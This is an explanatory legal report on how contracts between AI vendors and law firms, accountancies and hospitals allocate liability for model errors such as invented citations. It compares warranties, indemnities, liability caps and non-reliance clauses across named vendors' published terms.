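# How contracts between AI vendors and professional firms allocate liability for model errors

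## The parties, the contracts between them and who is liable by default

Law firms, accountancy practices, consultancies and hospitals now use artificial intelligence (AI) to research, draft, calculate and summarise. A mistake that the professional misses can cost a client money or harm a patient, and who bears the loss depends largely on a set of contracts. The company that trained the AI model sets terms for its customers, the firm agrees terms with whoever sold it the tool, the client has an agreement with the firm, and an insurer covers the firm against clients' claims. *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman of a 2026 statement on English law, treats contract as the likely main way of allocating liability for AI, with the general law of negligence applying where the parties have allocated none.

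Besides settling who finally pays for an error, a contract can oblige a vendor to test its product, report faults or open its records, whether or not any statute requires this. The same few clauses govern both who pays and how far the vendor accepts these duties, though the two questions are separate.

### From the developer to the client

The chain starts with the model developer, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains the model and sells access to it. Many professionals never deal with the developer. They buy from an application vendor, which builds a product for their profession on a developer's model. One such vendor is Harvey, whose AI tool many law firms use for research and drafting. Harvey's *Subprocessor List* (2026), a register of the outside companies that handle its customers' data, includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon as AI providers. Thomson Reuters'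 legal assistant CoCounsel has run on models from OpenAI and Google, according to a guide from the Illinois ARDC, the state's regulator of lawyers. The law firm Freshfields (2026) reports that it is testing a new CoCounsel that uses Anthropic's technology. A lawyer using one of these products may not know whose model produced an answer.

The first contract is between the developer and the application vendor. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow a customer to build products for its own users, and require the customer to warn those users that factual statements in the output (whatever the system returns in response to a user's input) may be false and need independent checking.

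The second contract is between the application vendor and the firm. Under Harvey's *Platform Agreement* (2026), the firm accepts that output "is not legal advice" and may contain errors. Harvey remains responsible for its subcontractors' performance, so a firm with a complaint about a model in the product takes it to Harvey, not the model's developer.

The third contract is between the firm and its client, usually an engagement letter that sets out the work and the fee. Professional rules restrict how much liability the firm can exclude in it. The firm's malpractice insurer (in the UK, professional indemnity insurer) covers its liability to clients for faulty work. An insurer that has paid a claim can generally take over the firm's rights against anyone else responsible (subrogation). It gets only the rights the firm had, so a contract that limits what the firm can recover from its vendor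 also limits what the insurer can recover.

Some firms contract directly with the model developer rather than through an application vendor. In April 2026 Freshfields announced a multi-year agreement with Anthropic and said 5,700 of its people had access to Claude models through the firm's own platform. Legal IT Insider's *Willkie Farr partners with OpenAI to develop proprietary AI platforms and solutions* reports that Willkie Farr, another international law firm, is giving all its staff ChatGPT Enterprise and building its own tools on OpenAI's models. Hospitals do the same. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Healthcare with US hospitals* (2026) names Cedars-Sinai, HCA Healthcare and Boston Children's Hospital among the first users.

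The developers are also targeting these buyers directly. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic released 12 plugins for particular areas of legal practice in May 2026. Fortune (2026) observed that the company was no longer just "the invisible layer underneath Harvey or Legora", Legora being another legal application vendor. A firm that buys directly from a developer is subject to the developer's terms with no intermediary, and is responsible for whatever it builds on top of the model. If it instead runs a freely downloadable model on its own servers, it may have no vendor to claim against.

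### What counts as a model error

A model error is output that is false, incomplete or unsuitable for the task. It can also be a wrong action by an AI agent, a system that carries out steps such as sending a message or making a payment. In law, the familiar example is a hallucination, where the tool cites a judgment that no court gave and the lawyer includes the citation in a court filing. An accountant might ask for a tax calculation and receive one that uses last year's rate. In medicine, a summary of a patient's record might omit a penicillin allergy, so the doctor prescribes penicillin.

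OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) warn that financial output may be "inaccurate, delayed, or outdated". They tell users of the healthcare product to verify its output and exercise independent judgment about the patient, and they make users responsible for what agents do on their behalf.

The parties can still disagree about whose error it was. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability*, a law firm's note on contract drafting, gives the example of an AI-generated financial model. The supplier may resist liability if the customer provided flawed data or acted on the result without the human review the contract required. The customer will reply that the supplier chose to use AI, picked the model and was best placed to test the output. A consultancy can have to make the customer's argument to its AI vendor and also answer it when its own client makes it.

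### The professional answers to the client

An error does not by itself make anyone liable. A professional owes the client reasonable skill and care. In English law, according to DAC Beachcroft, the test is what one would expect of a competent member of the profession. American malpractice law starts from a similar standard, though it varies between states and professions.

Courts have said little so far about how this applies to AI. The fullest treatment for England and Wales is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026), a Legal Statement published by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group with government backing. The statement covers unintended harm and does not bind judges. Its general conclusion, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), is that established principles can deal with these harms without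 a special legal framework.

Vicarious liability explains why a professional cannot shift the blame to an AI tool. An employer is vicariously liable for its employees, meaning it answers for their wrongs even if it did nothing wrong itself. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a wrong for which somebody else answers. But Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* explains that an employer can still be vicariously liable if an employee acts wrongfully while using AI. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports the Taskforce's view that a professional may also be negligent for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have used it.

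Because the test is whether the professional took reasonable care, the client bears the loss from some errors. A lawyer who never opens the judgments the tool cited has plainly fallen short, but a doctor who checks an AI summary as thoroughly as competent colleagues would and still misses a well-hidden omission may not have. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) confirms that the test from the 1957 Bolam case still applies to clinicians who use AI. Under that test, a doctor is not negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper.

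The firm can be liable even if it took reasonable care. If it promised a result, such as a stated level of accuracy, any shortfall breaches the contract. The law may also impose a non-delegable duty, which requires an organisation to ensure that care is taken, whoever does the work. NHS trusts owe their patients such a duty, and Burges Salmon notes that a trust cannot escape it by arguing that a defect in an AI tool was the developer's fault. A trust may therefore have to compensate a patient even if its own staff used the tool sensibly.

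The firm is the natural defendant when a client sues over a model error. The client usually has no contract with the vendor, and both Harvey's agreement and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement deny outsiders any right to enforce them. A client can sometimes sue a vendor in negligence or under product liability law, but the Taskforce thinks that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm downstream.

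A firm that has compensated its client must rely on its contract with the vendor to recover any of the money. English law offers one other route, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which lets a person who is liable for damage claim a share from anyone else liable for the same damage. The Act helps only if the vendor was also liable to the client, which is hard to show. The firm also cannot easily claim against the vendor's own suppliers. If an application vendor has bought access on OpenAI's standard terms, those terms give the vendor's customers no contractual claim against OpenAI.

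### The clauses that decide what the firm recovers

Six kinds of clause do most of the work in the contract between vendor and firm.

| Clause | What it is | The question it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | A promise that something is so, for example that the product matches its documentation. Breach gives a claim for damages. | What did the vendor promise about the tool? |
| Indemnity | A promise to pay the other party's losses from a defined kind of claim, often with a duty to defend that claim. | Who pays when an outsider sues? |
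| Excluded losses | Kinds of loss, usually under the label "indirect" or "consequential", that a party cannot recover at all. | Which losses count? |
| Liability cap | The most that one party may have to pay the other under the contract. | How much can the firm recover? |
| Audit right | A right to inspect the other party's systems or records, or to receive reports on them. | What can the firm find out about the tool? |
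| Data-use clause | Rules on what the vendor may do with inputs and outputs, including training models on them, and how long it keeps them. | Who may use the client's information, and will a record survive? |

To recover money from a vendor, a firm generally first needs records of what the system returned, and the audit and data-use clauses can help or hinder it in getting them. It then needs a ground for the claim, typically a broken warranty or an event that the indemnity covers. Next it has to show that the contract does not exclude compensation paid to a client from the losses it can recover. The cap then limits how much of the remaining loss it can recover. A high cap does not help a firm that fails at an earlier step, so comparing caps alone gives a poor picture of who bears the risk.

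### Published terms and private deals

Anthropic, OpenAI and Harvey post terms on their websites, but these may not be the terms a large firm signed. About two years after ChatGPT's launch, two technology lawyers writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described three levels of contract: off-the-shelf agreements for individuals and small businesses, enterprise versions for larger ones, and negotiated deals for only the largest customers. Buyers who paid more generally got more protection, including higher liability caps.

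Negotiated changes often appear in the order form, which records what the customer is buying and at what price. In OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the order form overrides all the other documents if they conflict. Parties seldom publish their order forms. Freshfields' announcement covers early access to new models, joint development and deployment across 33 offices, but not liability. An outsider cannot tell whether the firm obtained a higher liability cap or a promise about accuracy, or accepted the standard wording.

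Morgan Lewis, whose lawyers negotiate such deals, finds that broad disclaimers of responsibility for output remain common in standardised AI products, while sophisticated customers increasingly ask for testing obligations, measurable accuracy standards and real remedies. This is informed evidence of what buyers seek, but it does not show how often they get it.

Few figures are available on AI vendors' contract terms. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* uses anonymised data from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts. Only 17% of the AI contracts in that sample promised that the product would match its documentation, and only 33% offered an indemnity against third-party intellectual property claims. Harvey's published terms and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, however, contain both. The sample covers AI vendors in general, and those that sell to big law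 firms seem to offer more than average, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a professional firm will find in its own contract.

Vendors also revise their published terms. Anthropic can generally do so on 30 days' notice and Harvey on 15. A new version of OpenAI's agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks such revisions. The outcome of a dispute may therefore depend on which version applied when the error occurred.

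The published terms are nearly the whole contract for a small practice that clicks "accept". A global firm probably gets terms at least as good, since a buyer with bargaining power has little reason to accept less than the vendor offers everyone. Disputes may not reveal those negotiated terms, because all three companies send most customer disputes to arbitration, which is normally private.

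## Warranties and disclaimers: what vendors promise about accuracy

In their standard terms, Anthropic, OpenAI, Harvey, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis decline to promise that output will be correct. OpenAI, Harvey and Thomson Reuters promise that the service will match its documentation (the manuals and guides that describe how it works). That promise seldom helps a firm whose tool cites a case that doesn't exist, and a firm that wants a stronger promise has to negotiate for it.

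### The standard clauses

Anthropic promises the least. It warrants that it has authority to enter into the contract and that doing so does not break its own corporate rules. It supplies its services and their output "as is", so the customer takes them with any faults, and it disclaims any warranty that they are "accurate, complete or error-free". It also excludes implied warranties, which are promises that apply by law unless the parties agree otherwise, such as a promise that a product is fit for the buyer's purpose.

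In the May 2025 version of its agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will conform "in all material respects" with the documentation, but disclaims any warranty that customer content, which includes output, will be accurate. ConductAtlas' *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements* (2026) quotes the same disclaimer from the version that took effect on 1 January 2026, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows that version still in place in October. That version almost certainly keeps the warranty too, since OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers, which the federal purchasing agency approved in April 2026, has both clauses in the same words as the May 2025 text. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older version, paired them in much the same way. The warranty does not cover features that OpenAI labels as beta or early access, and OpenAI accepts no liability for them.

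Harvey promises that the service will conform to its specifications, including the documentation, and that it will provide the service "in a professional and workmanlike manner" with suitably skilled employees. It also promises that, to its knowledge, the service infringes nobody's intellectual property and its provision of the service will comply with the law. A firm might rely on the "workmanlike" promise if Harvey had released an update without testing it, because that promise concerns how Harvey does its work. A wrong answer alone would not be enough, since the firm would have to prove what Harvey did.

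Thomson Reuters, which sells CoCounsel, also warrants that its online services will match their documentation. But its general terms for US customers make the customer "solely responsible" for the accuracy and review of any output (Thomson Reuters, 2023). In January 2026 the company added *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* (Thomson Reuters, 2026), which take priority over the general terms. They cover ownership, data and permitted uses, but contain no promise about accuracy.

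LexisNexis' *General Terms and Conditions* (2025) are closer to Anthropic's. The company warrants that it has the right to supply the service, provides everything else "as is", and excludes liability for loss resulting from errors or omissions. Its one promise specific to AI is that it will not train large language models on what customers type or upload. LexisNexis probably makes this promise but does not warrant accuracy because it controls its own training decisions but cannot fully control what a model writes.

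A single interface can also combine products covered by different terms. LexisNexis disclaims all responsibility for the output of "General AI", its label for outside AI services that users can access from within its product. Luminance, another legal AI vendor, tells users in its *AI and Legal Disclaimer* that additional terms apply when they use LexisNexis' Protégé assistant through Luminance. A lawyer may therefore have to work out which component produced an answer before they can tell what a vendor has promised about it.

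Microsoft has been narrowing its promises to business customers. In August 2026 it extended its warranty disclaimer for free consulting deliverables to paid ones, according to SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update August 2026* (2026). The change applies where the customer has no separate services agreement, so a firm that pays Microsoft to build it an AI tool should check whether it has such an agreement. Microsoft revised its terms on AI output again in November, and its *Summary of Changes* (2026) describes that revision only as a clarification.

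A professional who uses a personal account for client work is no better off. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT as they stood in November 2025. None of the six providers gave any assurance of accuracy, and all disclaimed warranties for both free and paying users. Microsoft's consumer terms went further, stating that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" (quoted in TweakTown's *Microsoft's Copilot terms say it's for 'entertainment purposes only'*). Windows Central reported that a Microsoft spokesperson called this legacy language from when Copilot was a search companion in Bing and promised to change it. The explanation is plausible because Microsoft's *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms* contain a very similar sentence, but deleting the sentence from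 the Copilot terms would not create a warranty.

### Why an invented citation is rarely a breach

Suppose a lawyer relies on a court judgment that a research tool invented. The firm compensates its client, then claims that the vendor breached its documentation warranty. To succeed, the firm must overcome five objections.

1. The firm must find a statement in the documentation that the tool contradicted. A typical user guide describes functions: the user enters a question and the system returns an answer with references. A tool that returns an answer with a false reference has still performed that function.
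2. The vendor will read the warranty together with the rest of the contract. Harvey's customers accept at the start of the agreement that output may contain errors, and Harvey ends its warranty clause by declining to promise error-free use. A tribunal tries to give effect to every clause. It is therefore unlikely to treat a general promise about documentation as a guarantee against errors that both parties expected.
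3. The mismatch must be material. One false citation among thousands of answers looks like the occasional error that the parties foresaw, so the firm would probably need evidence of a pattern.
4. OpenAI's warranty applies only when the customer uses the service in accordance with the agreement, which makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating the accuracy of output. If nobody at the firm looked up the judgment, any vendor will also argue that this omission caused the loss.
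5. The remedy may be worth little. If a Thomson Reuters service does not match its documentation, the customer's only remedy is free repair or replacement, which does nothing for a client who has already lost money.

The first two objections are much weaker if the documentation contains a specific claim. If a vendor's guide stated that every citation links to a judgment in its database, an invented case would contradict that claim, and a general warning about errors would be a less convincing answer. A firm therefore needs to know which documents count as documentation under the contract.

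| Vendor | What counts as documentation | Conditions | Remedy for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (May 2025) | Documentation that OpenAI gives the customer or publishes | The customer must use the service as agreed | Damages, within the contract's limits |
| Harvey | Technical and other documents about using the service, which Harvey may update | None in the warranty itself | Damages, within the contract's limits |
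| Thomson Reuters | Manuals, guides and other materials on the service's capabilities, operation and use | The customer must not have caused the problem by ignoring instructions or modifying the product | Repair or replacement only |

Thomson Reuters's definition helps customers most because it covers materials about what the product can do, but the company offers the weakest remedy. OpenAI's definition might cover an accuracy figure in its published documentation. Harvey can change its documents during the contract, so a firm that relies on a statement in them should keep a dated copy.

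### How common these warranties are

Mack's article on the TermScout data also compares the AI contracts with contracts for software sold as an online service. CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal technology, published the article in 2025.

| Term in the contract | AI vendors | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commitment to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
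| Cap on the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Cap on the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Vendor's right to use data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

AI vendors cap their liability only slightly more often than other software companies do. The bigger difference is that they promise less, and if a customer has no broken promise to sue over, the cap may never apply.

Mack found that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability. Mack also asserts that the caps are frequently below industry norms, but gives no figures for their size. People often misquote the study as showing that 88% of vendors cap liability at one month's fees, which the article never mentions. The standard terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Harvey, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis all refer to twelve months' fees.

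The percentages call for caution because Mack does not disclose how many AI contracts the sample contained, which vendors wrote them or when. The "thousands of IT services agreements" mentioned in the article are TermScout's whole collection. TermScout also sells contract certification, so it has a commercial interest in showing that contract quality varies. If the AI sample held only 50 contracts, the margin of error on the 17% figure would be about ten percentage points either way. The gap from 42% would probably remain, but 17% is not an exact measure of the market.

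### How often professional tools are wrong

The cost of an accuracy warranty to a vendor depends on how often its product fails, and public measurements quickly go out of date. In 2024 Magesh, Surani and colleagues put just over 200 questions to three legal research tools: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, the last two from Thomson Reuters. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) they reported that the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. They counted both false statements and answers whose cited source did not support them, so the figures cover much more than invented cases.

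In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, published a later test of ChatGPT and three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on about 200 American legal research questions. Each system answered about 80% of the questions accurately, compared with about 70% for the lawyers in the test. This test and the earlier study used different questions and definitions of error, so the change in the figures does not measure progress.

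Both are now out of date for a buyer because AI models have improved a great deal since. Neither covers tax calculations or patient summaries. A firm that wants to know a product's error rate on its own kind of work before buying will have to measure it, and it can make the vendor answerable for the result.

### A warranty that a firm could enforce

According to Mack, vendors object that rigid warranties are hard to enforce because AI is probabilistic, meaning that its answers vary and some will always be wrong. Mack suggests tiered warranties linked to performance measures, with remedies such as retraining or service credits. The vendors' objection is a good one against a promise that every answer will be right, but it is much weaker against a maximum error rate, which already allows for some failures.

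For example, a litigation practice buying a case-law research tool would first have to agree with the vendor on what counts as an error. They might count an answer as wrong if it cites a case that does not exist, misstates what a real case decided or omits a leading authority. They would then agree on what the test questions should cover. The firm would write the questions from its ordinary work and keep them from the vendor, which could otherwise tune the product to pass. Two qualified lawyers would mark each answer separately, and a third would settle any disagreement.

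The number of questions in a trial matters more than buyers may expect. Suppose the vendor promises an error rate of no more than 5%, and the firm wants to be able to end the contract if the true rate is 10%. In a trial of 20 questions, a tool that is wrong 10% of the time has a 12% chance of making no mistakes (0.9 to the power of 20). Fifty questions are still too few. If the trial allows up to three errors, a tool with a 5% error rate fails about 24% of the time, and one with a 10% rate passes about 25% of the time.

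A standard formula gives the number needed:

n ≈ [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the promised rate (0.05) and p₁ the unacceptable one (0.10). The values z₁ and z₂ reflect how much risk each side will take of an unfair result. If the vendor accepts a 5% risk of failing with a compliant tool, and the firm a 5% risk of passing a bad one, both are 1.645. The calculation is then:

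n ≈ [(1.645 × 0.218 + 1.645 × 0.300) / 0.05]² ≈ 290

The parties could round this up to 300 questions and allow at most 21 errors. The exact risk of wrongly failing a tool with a 5% error rate would then be 4.9%, and the risk of wrongly passing one with a 10% error rate would be 4.6%. A firm willing to take a 20% risk of passing a bad tool could use about 150 questions. Distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 6% one at the original level of risk would take about 5,600 questions, so the contract should leave a clear gap between the promised rate and the rate that triggers a remedy. All these figures assume that the questions are independent of each other, so ten rewordings of one question would not count as ten questions.

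The firm will probably want a stricter limit for invented cases than for incomplete answers. It can test both with the same 300 questions. If the tool invents no cases, the firm can be 95% confident that it invents them in fewer than 1% of answers to questions of that kind.

The warranty should require a test at the start and another, with fresh questions, whenever the vendor changes the underlying model, because the product will change. LexisNexis can alter its services without notice. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI has to notify the customer only if an update materially reduces functionality, and the customer then has five business days to decide whether to terminate.

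If the tool fails, the contract might give the vendor 30 days to fix and retest it, then allow the firm to get a refund for the affected period and end the contract. A right to compensation for payments the firm makes to clients would be worth more, though the contract's other limits on liability might still prevent the firm from recovering that money.

The warranty also has to override the vendor's standard disclaimer, and where it should go depends on the vendor. In OpenAI's agreement, the order form takes priority. Harvey does not list the order form among the documents that make up its terms, so an accuracy promise in a Harvey order form should state that it is part of the terms and overrides the disclaimer. Thomson Reuters' legal AI terms rank the order form below the company's usage policy and the terms of outside AI providers. Thomson Reuters' *AI Usage Policy* (2026) requires a qualified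 professional to review output before anyone uses it in advice. The company can change the policy by posting a new version, so a negotiated warranty could become subject to conditions that did not exist when the firm signed. Thomson Reuters' separate *Additional Terms for Services with Generative AI Skills* rank the order form first, so the company can evidently accept that ranking.

Even under a well-drafted error-rate warranty, the firm or its insurer bears the cost of the errors that both sides expected. If the vendor promises an error rate of at most 5% and the tool's true rate is 4%, the firm has no claim under the warranty when a wrong answer costs a client a million pounds. Such a warranty does protect the firm against a tool that is worse than promised. It also commits the vendor to regular testing, which none of the published warranties does.

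### Marketing claims and non-reliance clauses

Vendors make stronger claims about accuracy in their advertising than in their contracts. A sponsored article for CoCounsel on the legal news site Above the Law (July 2024) told lawyers that the product draws its output only from verified content and that engineers run "daily testing to ensure the highest levels of accuracy". Thomson Reuters, CoCounsel's vendor, declined in its general terms of November 2023 to promise that its services would be free of inaccuracies. LexisNexis invites lawyers on its British website to "move from question to confident advice in seconds", but warns in its American terms that AI may be inaccurate and that users must verify its output.

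A firm that bought a tool because of such a claim might sue for misrepresentation, a false statement that induces someone to enter into a contract. The claim would have to be a definite statement of fact. "The highest levels of accuracy" is probably too vague, but a statement that a tool uses only verified content, or that engineers test it every day, can be shown to be true or false.

Non-reliance clauses are meant to block these claims. Under Harvey's agreement, each party confirms that it "has not relied on any term or representation not contained in these Terms", and Thomson Reuters' general terms contain a similar statement. If the firm did not rely on the advertisement, the advertisement did not induce it to sign. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement replaces all earlier communications but contains no non-reliance statement. In English law, a clause that only makes the written contract the entire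 agreement stops a sales claim from becoming a contractual promise, but does not usually prevent the firm from suing for misrepresentation.

Non-reliance clauses are not always enforceable. Under section 3 of the UK's Misrepresentation Act 1967, a term that excludes liability for misrepresentation has effect only if it is reasonable, and the English courts have applied that test to non-reliance clauses. A small practice that could not negotiate has a better chance of defeating one than an international law firm with its own procurement team. English and Californian law, which between them govern Harvey's contracts, do not let a party exclude liability for its own fraud, so a vendor that knew its published accuracy figure was false could not rely on the clause.

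A firm can avoid most of this argument by asking the vendor, before signing, to confirm the important claims in writing, and then making the answers part of the contract. This works because both Harvey's and Thomson Reuters' clauses exempt statements that the contract itself contains. If a vendor refuses, that is evidence that it doesn't fully trust its own advertising.

Advertising law applies whatever the contract between a vendor and a firm says, because the contract does not bind regulators. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices, and state attorneys general enforce similar laws. The UK's Business Protection from Misleading Marketing Regulations 2008 cover advertising aimed at businesses. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarising patients' records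 and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and agreed to explain to customers how it calculated such figures, but the settlement did not require it to pay the hospitals.

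## Indemnities: why copyright claims are covered and wrong answers are not

To win a warranty claim, a firm must prove that the vendor broke a promise. An indemnity is easier to use, because the firm need only show that an outsider has brought the kind of claim the vendor agreed to cover. Anthropic, OpenAI and Harvey all indemnify their customers and exempt these indemnities from their liability caps. But the indemnities cover only intellectual property claims, such as a publisher's complaint that output copies its book, and not a client's complaint that output was wrong.

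### How an indemnity works

Suppose a consultancy uses Anthropic's model Claude to draft a market report, and a research publisher sues the consultancy for copying two pages of a study. The consultancy notifies Anthropic, which under its terms takes over the defence, picks the lawyers, decides the strategy and negotiates any settlement. The consultancy has to cooperate, for instance by handing over its prompts and drafts, but it can reject a settlement that would make it admit wrongdoing or take on a continuing obligation. If the publisher wins, Anthropic pays the judgment.

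A firm can lose this protection through its own conduct. Anthropic does not have to pay if late notice or a lack of cooperation materially harms the defence. Harvey must still cover a claim after late notice, except for the harm the delay caused. It owes nothing if the firm settles or makes any admission without its consent, so a partner who apologises to the publisher before calling Harvey could lose the cover. OpenAI's main indemnity applies only to filed legal proceedings, so a firm that pays to settle a threatened claim may not get its money back.

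Anthropic promises to pay what "an arbitrator awards" under a settlement it has approved, although most settlements involve no arbitrator. The company probably intends to cover ordinary settlements too, but a firm that can negotiate should ask for wording that says so.

If an infringement claim looks likely, OpenAI and Harvey can also get a licence, substitute another product or, if neither is feasible, end the contract and refund prepaid fees. ConductAtlas' *Indemnities are sole remedy for third-party IP violations* (2026) quotes the sentence in OpenAI's current agreement that rules out any other remedy for such infringements. A firm that lost its drafting tool during a case would get a refund but no compensation for the disruption.

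### What falls outside the copyright cover

OpenAI's main indemnity covers its services but not their output. Its service terms of November 2026 add cover for output, but only for customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare and those who connect other software to its models through the API. The clause does not mention ChatGPT Business, so a small practice on that plan appears to have no cover if a draft ChatGPT writes for it copies someone's work. OpenAI does not indemnify beta features, and Anthropic covers only paid use.

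Further exclusions depend on what the firm does with the output.

| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI (output cover) | Harvey |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm edited the output | No cover to the extent that the claim arises from the edit | No cover | No specific exclusion, but no cover for material the firm added |
| The firm combined it with other products or content | No cover to the extent that the claim arises from the combination | No cover if the other products or services are not OpenAI's | No cover to the extent that the claim is attributable to material from elsewhere |
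| The firm ignored or switched off citation, filtering or safety features | No specific exclusion | No cover | No specific exclusion, but the firm must follow the documentation |
| The firm should have known of the infringement | No cover | No cover | No cover if its input was likely to produce infringing output |
| The claim concerns a trade mark and commercial use of the output | No cover | No cover | No specific exclusion |

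Professionals will find the exclusion for edited output the hardest to avoid. A lawyer who evaluates a draft properly, as the vendors expect in their terms, will usually change it. Anthropic's exclusion is limited by the words "to the extent", so correcting a date in one paragraph should not affect a claim about copying in another. OpenAI's clause has no such limit, so on a literal reading one changed word ends the indemnity, though a tribunal might hesitate to go that far. A firm can reduce the risk by asking for Anthropic's wording and by keeping the original output, which would show that the copied passage was there before anyone edited it.

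The exclusion for combinations also matters to application vendors. If Harvey's product mixes a model's output with text from a legal database, the model's developer could refuse to indemnify Harvey. Harvey would still have to indemnify the law firm at its own expense.

### A client's claim for a wrong answer

Suppose an accountant's AI tool calculates a client's tax at last year's rate. The tax authority charges the client £400,000 in penalties and interest, and the client sues the accountant for negligence.

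Anthropic's indemnity covers only claims that the accountant's use of the service, or the output, violates someone's IP rights. The client alleges carelessness, so Anthropic has no duty to defend or pay the claim. OpenAI's main indemnity covers only claims that its services infringe IP rights, and its additional cover applies only to claims that the customer's use of output does. Harvey's covers only claims that its service infringes IP rights. None of these clauses covers the client's claim, even if the vendor admits that its model made the mistake. OpenAI gives users of ChatGPT for Healthcare the same IP cover as other enterprise customers, so a hospital facing a claim over a model's mistake would not be covered either.

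Anthropic's contract makes indemnification the "sole and exclusive remedy" for third-party claims, but only "to the extent covered" by the indemnity. The indemnity does not cover negligence claims, so the accountant can still sue for breach of contract if Anthropic broke a promise in it.

The consultancy can also face a client's claim over copyright. If the publisher sues the client for distributing the market report, the client will try to recover its losses from the consultancy. The client cannot claim under Anthropic's indemnity, which protects only the customer (here, the consultancy) and its personnel, successors and assigns. The consultancy may be able to seek indemnity from Anthropic or OpenAI for the client's claim, because both cover allegations that output infringes any third party's rights. Harvey could refuse to indemnify the consultancy, because it covers only claims by the owner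 of the IP.

### The indemnities that firms give vendors

Firms also indemnify their vendors. OpenAI's November 2023 terms required customers to cover third-party claims related to their breaches of the agreement, the applications they had built on its service, or their input. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI replaced "Input" with "Customer Content", which the agreement defines as input and output, so customers also agreed to cover claims about what OpenAI's model writes.

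The version in force since January 2026 probably keeps this wording. The April 2026 edition for US government buyers otherwise follows the May 2025 indemnities closely, but it replaces the customer's indemnity with a numbered gap marked "[Reserved]", which suggests that the commercial text still had one to remove. This evidence is indirect, so a firm should read clause 13.2 in its own copy. OpenAI will evidently sell without the clause when it has to, though federal agencies have a particular reason to insist on the deletion, because US law generally bars them from promising open-ended payments.

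The wider wording could substantially increase what the accountant pays if a client sues OpenAI directly. Suppose a client sues both the accountant and OpenAI, and a court orders the accountant to pay £280,000 and OpenAI £120,000. Because the claim against OpenAI relates to output, OpenAI could ask the accountant to reimburse its £120,000 and its legal fees. The accountant would then bear the whole £400,000. If the claim against OpenAI failed, the accountant might still have to pay for OpenAI's defence. Developers will seldom be liable to a professional's client, so these fees may be the more realistic risk. A claim for contribution against OpenAI would not help the accountant, since the 1978 Act leaves contractual indemnities in force.

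OpenAI might not recover everything. Its contracts with customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK are governed by California law, and California courts have generally refused to apply a broadly worded indemnity to losses that the indemnified party caused by its own active negligence. The accountant could argue that releasing an inadequately tested model was active negligence. The accountant also has reason to check with its malpractice insurer, because many policies exclude liability that a firm assumes only by contract.

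Harvey asks its customers to cover fewer claims, only those that arise from or relate to their input or the documents they upload. The clause does not mention output. Harvey could argue that every answer relates to the question that prompted it, but the omission makes that argument difficult. If hackers stole a client's documents from Harvey and the client sued Harvey, the firm might have to cover the claim because it relates to documents the firm uploaded. A firm should ask for an exception for breaches the vendor caused. Anthropic also asks customers to cover claims related to their input and other data, and to use that breaks its usage policy or certain other restrictions.

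Staff who use individual accounts for client work may commit their firm to a broader indemnity. According to ConductAtlas (2026), OpenAI's terms for those accounts require business users to indemnify OpenAI against claims arising from their use of its "Services and Content".

OpenAI is not the only company to ask customers to indemnify it for output. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents from nine AI coding tools, as of February 2026. Two researchers independently classified the clauses on ownership, liability, data and permitted use. JetBrains makes users indemnify it for claims relating to "Your Inputs and Outputs". Replit asks for cover against any loss from a customer's use of its platform, while Cursor's clause is limited to unauthorised use, legal violations and content that users submit. The sample cannot show how common each type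 of clause is, because it mixes consumer and business terms and includes only a 2023 service-level agreement for Amazon's tool. But vendors of similar products do make different demands, and a firm can use this in negotiations. A firm that wants OpenAI to return to "Input" can also cite OpenAI's wording from 2023.

Treude also found that the documents treat an AI agent's actions as an extension of the user's intent, however little the user supervised them. If a consultancy's coding agent changes a client's systems overnight, a broad customer indemnity could therefore cover actions that nobody at the firm had seen.

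### Why vendors treat the two risks differently

A company can offer a copyright indemnity because it expects few claims against customers, or because customers will not buy without one. *Dream machine* (2026), a work on AI and the creative industries, is therefore too generous in calling an indemnity "a receipt", meaning evidence that the developer obtained permission for its training data. It lists indemnities from Adobe, Microsoft, Google and IBM, of which IBM's is uncapped. Microsoft announced its copyright commitment in September 2023, and about three months later the New York Times sued it and OpenAI for infringement.

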